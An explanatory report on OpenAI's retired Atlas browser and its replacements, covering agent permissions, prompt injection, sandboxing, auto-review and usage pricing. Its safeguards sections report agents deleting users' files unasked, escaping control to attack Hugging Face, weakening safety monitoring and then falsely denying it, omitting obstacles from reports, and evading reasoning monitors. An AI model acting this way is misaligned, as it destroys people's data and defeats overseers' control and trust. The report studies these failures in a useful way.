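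Atlas users could type a web address or a question in a new tab. On any site, they could open a sidebar to ask about the page, or highlight text they had written in a form and have ChatGPT edit it. One early tester, a college student, no longer had to take screenshots of lecture slides to get practice questions from ChatGPT. By default, OpenAI did not train its models on the pages people visited.

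Agent mode could act on sites where the user was signed in, but it could not use saved passwords or autofill data, and the pages it opened did not appear in the user's browsing history. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, where it could use an account only if they approved it. Engst had some success using it to digitize tables from a book that other text-recognition tools could not read, but wrote in TidBITS that the agent moved through websites very slowly.

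### Why OpenAI wanted a browser

A chatbot on its own website has access to little more than what the user types or uploads. OpenAI argued at the launch that the browser is where a person's work, tools and context come together, and that building ChatGPT into it would bring the company closer to a "super-assistant".

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the browser. Forrester's *Don't Call It A Browser War* pointed out that OpenAI could now follow what users did outside ChatGPT and would control some of the infrastructure its agents needed. If the browser handled logins, for example, an agent could more easily shop for its user. *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) described the goal as making ChatGPT the starting point for going online. Someone who types a question into a new Atlas tab may never visit Google. Altman called AI a "rare once-a-decade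 opportunity" to rethink the browser.

The benefit to users was less obvious. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* called the first version a stripped-down Chrome with OpenAI's services in place of Google's. It found that Atlas gave people little reason to switch from using ChatGPT in the app or in the browser they already had.

OpenAI then spent months adding features that other browsers already offered. The *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes list 17 updates in the 20 weeks after the launch. OpenAI added vertical tabs and an option to make Google the default search engine in November, separate profiles in December and tab groups in January. On March 10, nine days before the merger news, it let users sign in with several ChatGPT accounts. Few of the changes gave Chrome users a new reason to switch, but people who did switch would have missed these features if Atlas had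 lacked them.

In February, OpenAI said it had made Atlas's agent mode more persistent at tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails. It also adjusted the automatic switch between chat and agent mode, because users were getting stuck after accidentally sending ordinary messages to the agent. Users of the July desktop app had similar trouble telling Chat from Work.

### How much people used it

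In May 2026, Atlas accounted for 20.3% of the agent traffic measured by the cybersecurity company HUMAN Security, according to PPC Land (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser had about 47%. These figures measure agents' activity, not the number of people who browsed with Atlas.

A fifth of that traffic is a respectable share for a browser that ran only on Macs. But a few people who gave their agents long tasks could have produced much of it, and the figure leaves out anyone who only read the news in Atlas. The browser may therefore have had a small audience, and the figure doesn't show how many people had made it their main browser.

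OpenAI had tried to increase that number with a promotion that gave users higher usage limits in Atlas for up to seven days if they made it their default browser. This was a small reward for moving their bookmarks and passwords and changing their habits.

### The closure and what users had to save

James Sun, who announced the closure for OpenAI on X on July 9, said that getting people to change browsers had proved much harder than adding features to the browsers they already used. He also said that developing a new browser did not make good use of OpenAI's strengths, its models and agents. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reported these explanations, along with complaints that the promised Windows, iPhone and Android versions had never been released, even for public testing.

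The first explanation is believable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is shutting down its AI browser* (2026) also blamed people's habits more than the technology, and its writer admitted that Chrome was hard to leave. But the slow agent and the lack of a Windows version, which left Windows users unable to switch, suggest that habit was not the only obstacle.

OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users 31 days' notice that Atlas would stop working on August 9 and said it might no longer open after that. OpenAI explained that browsers need constant security maintenance and that it did not want people to keep using one that might stop receiving it. A later OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms that Atlas has been retired and no longer receives updates. The page does not give the retirement date, but OpenAI appears to have kept to its timetable.

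Moving into Atlas had been easier than moving out. New users could import bookmarks, passwords and history from their old browser, and since January also cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites. On the way out, they had to do the following themselves:

- **Bookmarks:** export them as a file and import it into another browser.
- **Open tabs and history:** bookmark or copy any pages they wanted to keep.
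- **Passwords:** export them as a spreadsheet-style file, import it elsewhere and then delete it, because anyone who opens the file can read the passwords.
- **Signed-in sessions:** sign in to each website again.

The July notice did not mention saved passwords, but the retirement page tells anyone who can no longer access a password to use the website's account recovery process. The notice was confusing about cookies. It said that Atlas would offer ways to export them "where available", but elsewhere it said that another browser could not import them.

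ChatGPT conversations were safe because OpenAI stored them separately. Browser memories were also separate from ChatGPT's memories, so deleting chats did not delete them. OpenAI warned that uninstalling Atlas might not remove this data either, and directed requests about it to its privacy portal or support team.

### The browser inside the ChatGPT app

The browser OpenAI added to Codex in April was little more than a preview window. According to OpenAI's *In-app browser*, it did not support signing in, cookies or extensions.

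The July version supports all three, as well as multiple tabs, downloads, autofill and password managers. Users open it from Work or Codex, on Mac or Windows, and see the same page as the agent. They can sign in themselves when the agent reaches a login screen, then let it continue. They can also comment on part of a page to request a change, which is useful when the agent is building a website or a report.

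OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the browser for public pages, websites in development and tasks that people want to keep inside the app. The browser does not share logins with Chrome, so a user who is signed in to a supplier's website in Chrome has to sign in again in ChatGPT.

OpenAI kept improving the desktop app's built-in browser after closing Atlas. At the end of July, it added suggestions for web addresses and a way to return to pages from the browsing history, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* (2026). A later feature, site tools, lets a website offer the agent specific actions. On a shopping site, for example, the agent can send a structured request to update the cart, much as it would use a plugin, instead of having to find and click the right button. Site tools rely on a proposed web standard called WebMCP and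 work only on sites that adopt it. They are available only in the built-in browser, not in Chrome, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, so OpenAI is treating its own browser as more than a stopgap.

### The Chrome extension

The extension's Side Chat does much of what the Atlas sidebar did, answering questions about the page a person is reading. The extension also lets the agent work in Chrome and use sites where the person is already signed in.

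Since the July 30 update, Side Chat has been able to summarize YouTube videos, explain highlighted text and compare several open tabs. In TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* (2026), Eric Hal Schwartz opened tabs for a weather forecast, a hiking guide, a museum and a pizza restaurant, and asked for a plan for Saturday afternoon. ChatGPT suggested hiking before the forecast showers, then lunch and the museum. This was a small, easy test, but it needed information from all four tabs, which Schwartz would otherwise have had to copy into ChatGPT. Tom's Guide found the features almost identical to those of Google's Gemini in Chrome.

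For longer tasks, the agent keeps its work together in its own group of tabs. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide written before the July release, gives the example of updating a customer's Salesforce account from phone call notes. During installation, Chrome may ask for permission to read and change data on all websites, but by default the agent still asks the user before working on a new site. It must also ask each time before consulting the browsing history. OpenAI says it stores browser activity only when it becomes part of a task, for example as a screenshot or text the agent has read.

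The table compares Atlas with its two desktop replacements.

| | Atlas | Built-in browser | Chrome with the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabs | Tab groups, vertical tabs and tab search | Several tabs, which the agent can move between | Chrome's tabs, with the agent's in a separate group |
| Logins | The user's sign-ins in Atlas, or a logged-out mode | Its own sign-ins | The user's existing sign-ins in Chrome |
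| Downloads | By the user but not the agent | By the user or the agent, which may ask first | Chrome's downloads, which the extension may ask to manage |
| Bookmarks | Yes, with import from other browsers | OpenAI's guide describes none | Chrome's bookmarks |
| Everyday browsing | Meant as the user's main browser | Meant mainly for tasks in ChatGPT | The user keeps Chrome as the main browser |
| What the agent can see | Pages the user had not hidden, and optional browser memories | Pages on sites the user has allowed | Pages on sites the user has allowed, and history if the user agrees each time |

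### A third browser in the cloud

OpenAI also introduced a cloud browser that runs on its own servers, so Work can continue a web task after the user closes their laptop. Users can start these tasks from the website or a phone. The cloud browser is available on most paid plans, but not to Free or Go users.

The cloud browser also has its own cookies and sign-ins. Users enter a password in a form that sends it straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Websites can block this browser even if they work normally on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In that case, OpenAI suggests trying another site or opening the page in an ordinary browser.

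Suppose an office manager wants to combine price lists from three suppliers' websites in a spreadsheet. The Atlas agent could read prices on the pages, but it could not download the lists or open a spreadsheet on the computer. With the built-in browser, the agent can download the lists and use the app's other tools to combine them. With the extension, it can use the manager's existing logins. The cloud browser can check the prices overnight if the suppliers' sites allow it.

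The new arrangement is clearly better than Atlas for this kind of task. But Atlas had one set of logins for both the person and the agent, while the same manager may now have to sign in to a supplier's site in Chrome, in the desktop app and in the cloud, and remember which account each browser uses.

### Whether OpenAI abandoned the browser market

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months and folds everything* counted Atlas among the products OpenAI had launched and then dropped. Atlas had looked like "a shot at Chrome", but OpenAI closed it before releasing a version for Windows, which most desktop computers use.

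Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had split Atlas between the desktop app and the Chrome extension. It used a phrase from TechCrunch's Rebecca Bellan: "the browser is a feature, not the destination." Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, similarly called the move a reshuffle more than a retreat.

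Engadget is right about the agent. OpenAI turned a simple preview window into a browser that can sign in to websites and download files, and it kept adding features to it after Atlas closed. It would have had little reason to do this if it considered browsing a distraction.

The Decoder's interpretation fits better for ordinary browsing. OpenAI's own instructions told departing users to import their bookmarks into another browser "such as Chrome". Sun said the ChatGPT app would never exactly recreate Atlas, and that the team would focus on what agents needed. OpenAI probably wouldn't have suggested Google's browser if it were still competing to be people's main browser.

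OpenAI gave up much of the value Forrester had seen in owning a browser. It now sees what people do online only when they open Side Chat or give the agent a task. The extension also depends on Chrome, whose owner, Google, offers a competing assistant in the same window. In return, OpenAI can reach people who would never have changed browsers, including those on Windows. The exchange looks sensible for a company that sells an assistant, but it is much less ambitious than making ChatGPT the starting point for the internet.

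### Whether this was a merger

MacRumors described the March plan as one for an app that "unifies" ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas. Codex users got something like that, and users of the old ChatGPT app could keep it for more than six months. Atlas users had a month to stop using the browser, and their bookmarks, history and tabs did not carry over to the new app.

Security explains part of the difference, since an outdated browser is more dangerous than an outdated chat program, but not why OpenAI offered no way to move bookmarks and passwords directly into the browser meant to replace Atlas.

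It is also unclear how much of Atlas went into the new app. Engst suspected that much of its code did, but in the post quoted in *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas*, Sun mentioned only applying what the team had learned from Atlas users. The new browser could have been based mainly on the one in Codex.

OpenAI delivered the "browsing" it had promised in its March 31 funding announcement, but not the more ambitious merger described in the first reports. The agent got a better browser than it had in Atlas, but people who used Atlas as their main browser had to find another one.

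## Permissions, safeguards and failures

Before the merger, OpenAI separated some of its agents' riskier abilities by leaving live websites mainly to the agent in Atlas and local files mainly to Codex. The agent in the new desktop app can read private documents, read web pages written by strangers, and send data out through a website or plugin. Comparing a contract with a supplier's website may require all three abilities, but combining them in one agent means that text on the website could cause the agent to leak the contract.

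### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. In the contract example, someone could plant text on the supplier's site asking for the contract. If the agent followed that instruction, it would send the contract to a stranger, and the user might never see the planted text.

The problem is hard to eliminate because the harness puts the user's request and everything the agent reads into the same prompt. The model has to infer from context which instructions to follow. It can't ignore every instruction in a document, since people often ask an agent to follow a style guide or work through a colleague's list of corrections.

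OpenAI trains its models to give priority to instructions from trusted sources, and says that one such research project, IH-Challenge, improves resistance to prompt injection. But when it launched Atlas, the company warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack. In April 2026 it was similarly cautious about auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's risky actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that they did "not expect this class of system to become a source of deterministic guarantees". OpenAI's own testers had found ways to mislead auto-review into approving commands.

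In tests described in the same post, Auto-review blocked 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases that involved running harmful code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering. They said Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

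At a 99.3% catch rate, about seven attacks in every thousand would still get past the reviewer. Some of those would fail anyway, because the agent might ignore the planted text. But OpenAI wrote the test cases, and a real attacker can keep trying new wording until something works.

### What the user has connected

The simplest protection is to give the agent access to less data. For example, it cannot leak emails from a mailbox that nobody has connected. This protection doesn't interrupt the user once they have chosen what to connect, but the agent may lack information it needs.

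It does little once a connection exists. An email plugin is particularly risky because it brings in messages from strangers and may also be able to send replies. An agent can read unfamiliar pages more safely in the app's built-in browser than in Chrome, because the built-in browser does not share Chrome's logins.

Connections also depend on access tokens, digital keys that let software use an account without its password. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in March, researchers found a flaw in Codex that could have let someone with access to a shared code project steal other users' tokens. OpenAI fixed the flaw and limited what the tokens allow and how long they last. This was an ordinary software bug in a released product, and a better-behaved model would not have prevented it.

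### The sandbox

When the agent runs a command on the user's computer, the sandbox limits which files the command can change and whether it can use the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the model's judgment and still apply if the agent runs a harmful script. OpenAI explains in a post about the Windows version that a command starts with reduced permissions and that every program it launches inherits them.

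*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex applies the limits on Mac, Linux and Windows. Bolin writes that OpenAI regards model training as the foundation of safety and adds protections such as the sandbox to the harness in case training is not enough.

Codex's default limits stop a bad command from wiping the whole disk or uploading what it finds, but they do not protect the folder the agent is working in, where it can overwrite files such as last year's accounts. The agent may also read files outside the project, according to CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026). Whatever it reads could later leave the computer through a plugin or an approved website.

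The sandbox saves the user many interruptions. OpenAI published a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions by its own staff, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 were often mundane, such as fetching something from the network or running a simple script.

According to 龙, in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, Sottiaux told The Pragmatic Engineer podcast that Work tasks in the cloud run on a powerful virtual machine with very open permissions. Some users had installed the 3D modeling program Blender on it. If an agent deleted everything on that machine, the user's laptop would be unaffected, but the agent could still do harm through a connected email account.

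### Requests for approval

The sandbox determines what a command can do, and the approval settings determine when the agent must stop and ask to go further. OpenAI describes them as separate controls that work together. Codex can also ask before using a plugin to change something.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a plugin action always needs approval if the plugin labels it as destructive. The rule relies on the plugin's developer to apply the label, so it does not cover an unlabelled action that deletes customer records.

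Approvals also work only if the user understands the request. An accountant who sees a line of code and an "allow" button may have no basis for deciding. A scheduled task that needs permission at 3 a.m. has to wait until someone is awake to approve it.

Codex users can avoid requests for permission by switching to full access, which also removes the sandbox. They can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language that can do almost anything on a computer. Office workers are unlikely to set stricter rules than people at OpenAI.

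### Auto-review

OpenAI added auto-review to Codex in April 2026. When the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, the request goes to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer sees a shortened record of the conversation, the relevant tool calls and results, and the exact proposed action, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer weighs what the user wanted against the likely harm, so it may allow a risky deletion that the user clearly requested.

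If the reviewer refuses an action, it returns a reason, and the harness tells the agent not to try to get the same result another way. The agent must find a safer method or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the harness ends the turn. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

The reviewer nearly eliminates interruptions. In OpenAI's snapshot, it approved 713 of 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas a user approving everything by hand would have had to review all 720 requests.

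Auto-review is less reliable at stopping an agent that oversteps on its own than at stopping most of the prompt-injection attacks OpenAI tested. It blocked 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent transferred data unintentionally, weakened security or did something irreversible. It also refused 0.9% of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, though some of those refusals may have been right, since staff can approve things carelessly.

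These results predate the merger, when the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. In July, OpenAI said auto-review used its most advanced models and checked important actions in connected tools before they happened. The newer reviewer may well be better, because OpenAI's tests had found that stronger models spotted risks more reliably. But most people using Work are not programmers, and their requests may differ from those in the tests.

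Auto-review also has gaps that a better model would not close. It checks only actions that need approval, so it misses damage inside the sandbox. A model that was hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. In the version that OpenAI documented before the merger, the user still had to give the agent permission to control another program through the screen.

Anthropic uses a similar design in Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and recent versions start in that mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

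### Administrator settings and logs

Companies can set limits that employees cannot change. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces decide which plugins people can use, whether the agent can use the network, and which sensitive actions it can take in connected services. They can also replace part of the auto-review policy, for example to name the destinations their company trusts.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) show that these controls became more precise in the autumn. Since October 8, administrators have been able to allow a plugin for one role and disable it for another, so a company could let its finance team connect the accounting system without opening it to everyone. On October 16, OpenAI added content controls for Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook. It also left some riskier features off by default, including the option to publish a Site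 publicly.

These settings interrupt employees less than approvals do, but an employee may have to ask the IT department to enable a plugin. Someone also has to maintain the settings, because a plugin that was safe when it could only read documents may later gain the ability to send them.

OpenAI's Compliance API gives administrators a record of Work conversations and actions, and since September 11 audit logs have also recorded changes to Codex policies. If an agent sends a file to the wrong client, the company can use these records to trace how it happened but may not be able to get the file back. People with personal subscriptions have none of these administrative controls, although OpenAI offers the desktop agent even on its free plan.

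### The file deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on the same day as the desktop app. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that within a week, three users said the most capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had destroyed their data. The tech investor Matt Shumer reported losing "almost ALL" of the files on a Mac and acknowledged turning on full access. The developer Joey Kudish said the agent finished its task, then began a cleanup nobody had requested and deleted files from Kudish's home folder. Kudish recovered them from backups. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, said the agent ran destructive tests on a live database and emptied its tables.

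All three used a released model on real systems. It is unclear which of them used the desktop app and which used Codex another way.

In a July 16 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Sottiaux responded that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened in full access mode, with neither the sandbox nor auto-review running. The model had tried to make HOME, the name a computer uses for the location of a person's own folder, refer to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* concluded that this mistake explained Shumer's loss. The mistake does not seem to explain the emptied database, which Lemos attributed to destructive tests.

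OpenAI said such deletions were extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but gave no rate. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as writing, "This is of course not how we want the system to behave"; he did not simply blame users for choosing full access. Brockman also contacted Shumer to offer help.

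OpenAI had already warned, in safety documentation for the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, that a request as simple as "clean the folder" could hide a dangerous operation. Ticong reports that the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's account of its safety testing, said the model could be too persistent and could assume that anything not explicitly forbidden was allowed. In one case inside OpenAI, a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and force-deleted the workspaces on them. OpenAI recommended supervision for long coding jobs, but it released the model to everyone on the same day that it released an app for people who do not write code.

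By August, OpenAI had made Codex check the target of a deletion command before running it and had closed a path that let users enter full access mode by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse names such as HOME and introduced further safety training. The changes to the harness probably mattered more than the training at first, because Work and Codex were still running the July versions of GPT-5.6 on August 6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

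People continued to report losses, though neither case below has a confirmed cause. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person wrote that everything in a friend's Documents folder disappeared on September 22, the day the friend first used the desktop app on a Mac. The sandbox was on, and the session log showed no command that would have deleted the folder, so either something else removed the files or the log was incomplete. Another user, running the newer GPT-6 Sol in the command-line version of Codex, blamed Codex for more than $10,000 of damage after asking it to reboot a server (lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*).

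### The incidents OpenAI disclosed

The most serious known failures of OpenAI's agents happened outside the desktop app. In July, several models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 26, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

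More cases emerged in September, and OpenAI did not disclose all of them. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that its agents had reportedly made to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. It said it had not disclosed the edits because they were similar to incidents it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That was a poor reason, because a website's operators need to know about an intrusion even if another site has had a similar one.

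On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that the escaped agents had reached 12 more websites. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed tens of thousands of requests to a single news page. While making these requests, the agents had written a user's access key into a log that anyone could read. An agent in the desktop app could likewise expose a secret without sending it to an attacker.

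OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents, and by October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, before the combined app existed, so the total doesn't show how often the app fails. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

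Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases, which are more relevant to permissions. ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

The Hugging Face attack shows why a sandbox has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it as well as accidents, although it took place in a different environment and does not show that an agent could break out of the desktop app's sandbox. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity. Trębacz and colleagues had already observed that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval request as another obstacle.

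### What later models did in tests

In OpenAI's tests for their November release, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. The exception was that they tended not to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI found this problem in testing, not through complaints from app users, and has since reduced it by adding instructions in Codex.

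None of the app's permission controls would catch such an omission, because the agent does nothing forbidden. The user can ask the agent to list every source it tried, but has to trust the same model to make the list complete. The agent's command log is better evidence for users who can read it.

OpenAI's developer documentation describes another check, which examines a model's reasoning and actions while the agent works and can stop the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the check can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The agent does not have to wait for the check to finish before each action, so a quick deletion could be complete before the check responds.

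Such checks also become weaker if a model's written reasoning reveals less. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning could reveal about possible misbehavior. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that model was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The sandbox does not have this weakness because it blocks a command regardless of the reasoning behind it.

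### How often an agent should ask

The July deletions seem to strongly support requiring frequent approvals. Shumer and Kudish could have refused if their agents had asked before deleting anything. The user may also have information that is unavailable to any reviewing model, such as that an untidy folder contains the only copy of a thesis. Approvals also require the person who will bear the loss to take part in the decision.

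People soon stop reading approval requests that are nearly always harmless. OpenAI calls this "approval fatigue" and gives it as a reason for having a sandbox. The reviewer in OpenAI's snapshot refused only seven of 720 requests, so a person making the same decisions would approve about a hundred for each one they refused. At ten seconds each, reviewing all 720 would take two hours.

There is some evidence that even careful users approve coding agents' actions without looking closely. In a survey of 203 users, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one kind of action this way, according to CodeReport Global. The survey relied on users' own descriptions of their habits and did not measure whether any harm followed.

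Interruptions can also lead people to turn off their protection entirely. In the same forum thread as the Mac report, a Windows user said they had turned on full access because Codex could not create files in the sandbox without running scripts. About a day later, 240 GB of files were gone. The user blamed Codex, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the cause.

Even an attentive person would have had trouble catching the HOME mistake. The approval request might have shown a command to delete a folder by its name, HOME, which the agent had apparently just redefined to mean a temporary folder. Software can look up which folder the name refers to, as OpenAI's August fix does, so for this kind of error an automatic check is better than asking the user for approval.

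Nobody has published a comparison of people and auto-review on the same set of dangerous actions. Auto-review misses about one in ten overeager actions, which may be much better than a tired person clicking "allow" and worse than an expert with time to think. Until someone measures this, it is sensible to let the sandbox and auto-review handle routine requests and to ask the user about the few actions that are hard to reverse, such as emptying a database, paying an invoice or emailing a contract. The question should name the folder, amount or recipient in plain words, so that an accountant can answer it as well as a programmer can.

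## How usage is metered and priced

Almost everything the agent does in Work or Codex uses up a limited allowance, though OpenAI does not charge for auto-review. People who reach the limit have to wait or pay more. How quickly the allowance runs out depends on the task, and OpenAI has changed the limits many times since July.

### Why OpenAI charges for tasks by the token

A chat message usually takes one call to the model, while an agent task can take hundreds. With a flat price per request, renaming a file would cost as much as researching a market all afternoon, so OpenAI measures agent work in tokens.

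Each model has three rates. The lowest is for cached input, the repeated text that OpenAI's servers can reuse. New input costs more, and output, the text the model writes, costs the most. OpenAI's rate card for business customers gives the rates in credits, the unit in which customers buy extra usage. These were the rates for three models at the start of December, in credits per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
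|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 200 | 10 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50 | 2.5 | 250 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.5 | 0.25 | 12.5 |

In Chat, the same customers get unlimited quick answers in the Instant setting and pay 10 credits for each message that GPT-6.2 Sol answers with more reasoning, however much reasoning the user selects. In Work and Codex, a higher reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can make the model use more tokens, according to OpenAI's dollar price list for large companies.

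OpenAI's pricing page does not give the dollar price of a credit. Morph, a company that sells software for coding agents, calculated a price of 4 cents by comparing the credit rates with OpenAI's API prices for the same models. The dollar figures in the next example rely on that calculation.

### A short task and a long one

Suppose an office worker gives GPT-6.2 Sol two jobs. Correcting a few spreadsheet formulas takes five calls to the model, and comparing a year of invoices with supplier contracts takes 100. Both jobs start with a prompt of 20,000 tokens. Each later call repeats everything so far and adds 4,000 new tokens, and the model writes 800 tokens per call. This example uses invented token counts with OpenAI's rates.

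| | Short task | Long task |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 36,000 tokens: 0.036 × 50 = 1.8 credits | 416,000 tokens: 0.416 × 50 = 20.8 credits |
| Cached input | 104,000 tokens: 0.104 × 2.5 = 0.26 credits | 21,384,000 tokens: 21.384 × 2.5 = 53.46 credits |
| Output | 4,000 tokens: 0.004 × 250 = 1 credit | 80,000 tokens: 0.08 × 250 = 20 credits |
| Total | 3.06 credits, or about 12 cents | 94.26 credits, or about $3.77 |

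The long task needs 20 times as many calls but costs 31 times as much, because the harness resends a longer conversation with each call. More than half of its cost is for text the model has already processed. If OpenAI charged the full input rate for that text, the long task would cost 1,110 credits, or about $44.

The price also depends on the model. With the same number of tokens, the long task would cost about $15 on GPT-6.2 Astra and 30 cents on GPT-6 Luna. In practice, the two models would use different numbers of tokens, and a weaker model might need several attempts.

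OpenAI says a typical Codex task on GPT-6.2 Sol uses 2 to 15 credits, so the short task is ordinary and the long one is unusually large. The short task also uses fewer credits than a single 10-credit chat message. Agent work is therefore not always more expensive than chat, but its cost is much less predictable.

### The shared allowance

Most subscribers get a usage allowance with their plan rather than paying for each task. Work and Codex share this allowance with ChatGPT's tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where the plan offers them. Building a website with Sites also uses it, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

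Plus subscribers have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, and need allowance left in both to continue. The five-hour period begins with the first message in Work or Codex after the previous period ends. Someone who uses up the five-hour allowance in one hour has to wait up to four more hours, even with most of the weekly allowance left.

OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages in five hours to GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 to GPT-6.1 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. These ranges are too wide to plan a day's work around. According to Morph, OpenAI publishes no such numbers for the weekly limit. Users can check in the app's settings how much usage they have left, but they can't see exactly how much the next task will use.

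If the allowance runs out during a task, the agent can continue until it finishes its turn, within fair-use limits. This protects users from getting half a report. But a task uses the allowance even if the agent makes a mistake or doesn't finish.

The table shows the main plans in early December. The Business prices come from Morph's October list.

| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit in Work and Codex |
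|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No figures published |
| Go | $8 | No figures published |
| Plus | $20 | Yes |
| Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500 | $100, $200 and $500 | No |
| Business Standard | $25 a person, or $20 with annual billing | Yes |
| Business Premium | $125 a person, or $100 with annual billing | No |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | None with credit-based pricing |

### Buying more usage

Plus and Pro subscribers who reach a limit can buy credits, which last 12 months. They can also have OpenAI top up their balance automatically. In an example from OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, a customer with 40 credits left sets a minimum of 100 and a target of 500, and OpenAI immediately sells them 460. Customers can set a monthly cap on automatic purchases, but it does not cover credits they buy manually. If several tasks run at once, the balance can go below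 zero, and part of the next purchase covers the shortfall. A limited group of Free and Go users can now buy credits as well.

Some Plus and Pro subscribers can instead buy an instant reset, which restores both the five-hour and the weekly allowance. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that this brings the next allowance forward rather than adding an extra week of usage. The new week begins with the customer's next request. A customer who has run out saves only the wait until the normal renewal, which might be six days or just one. The reset applies immediately, so anyone who buys it before running out loses their remaining allowance.

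### Spending controls for organizations

An Enterprise customer on credit-based pricing buys a pool of credits for the whole workspace. OpenAI sets no per-person cap by default, so one employee running several agents could spend credits that colleagues were counting on.

Since June 18, administrators have been able to set monthly credit limits for the workspace, a group or one person, according to OpenAI's release notes for these customers. An employee who needs more credits can send a request describing the project and the reason. A company could therefore raise its accounting department's limit for the end of the financial year without raising everyone's.

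At smaller companies on the Business plan, employees use their own included allowance first, then credits the company has bought, if its spending controls allow it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says buying credits is optional, so a company that wants a fixed bill can buy none, but some employees will then have to wait once their allowance runs out.

OpenAI says Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month, though this varies a lot. A company that budgets only for a $20 seat may underestimate what its programmers will spend on credits. Office workers may use less, but OpenAI gives no similar average for Work.

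### Complaints and resets from July to September

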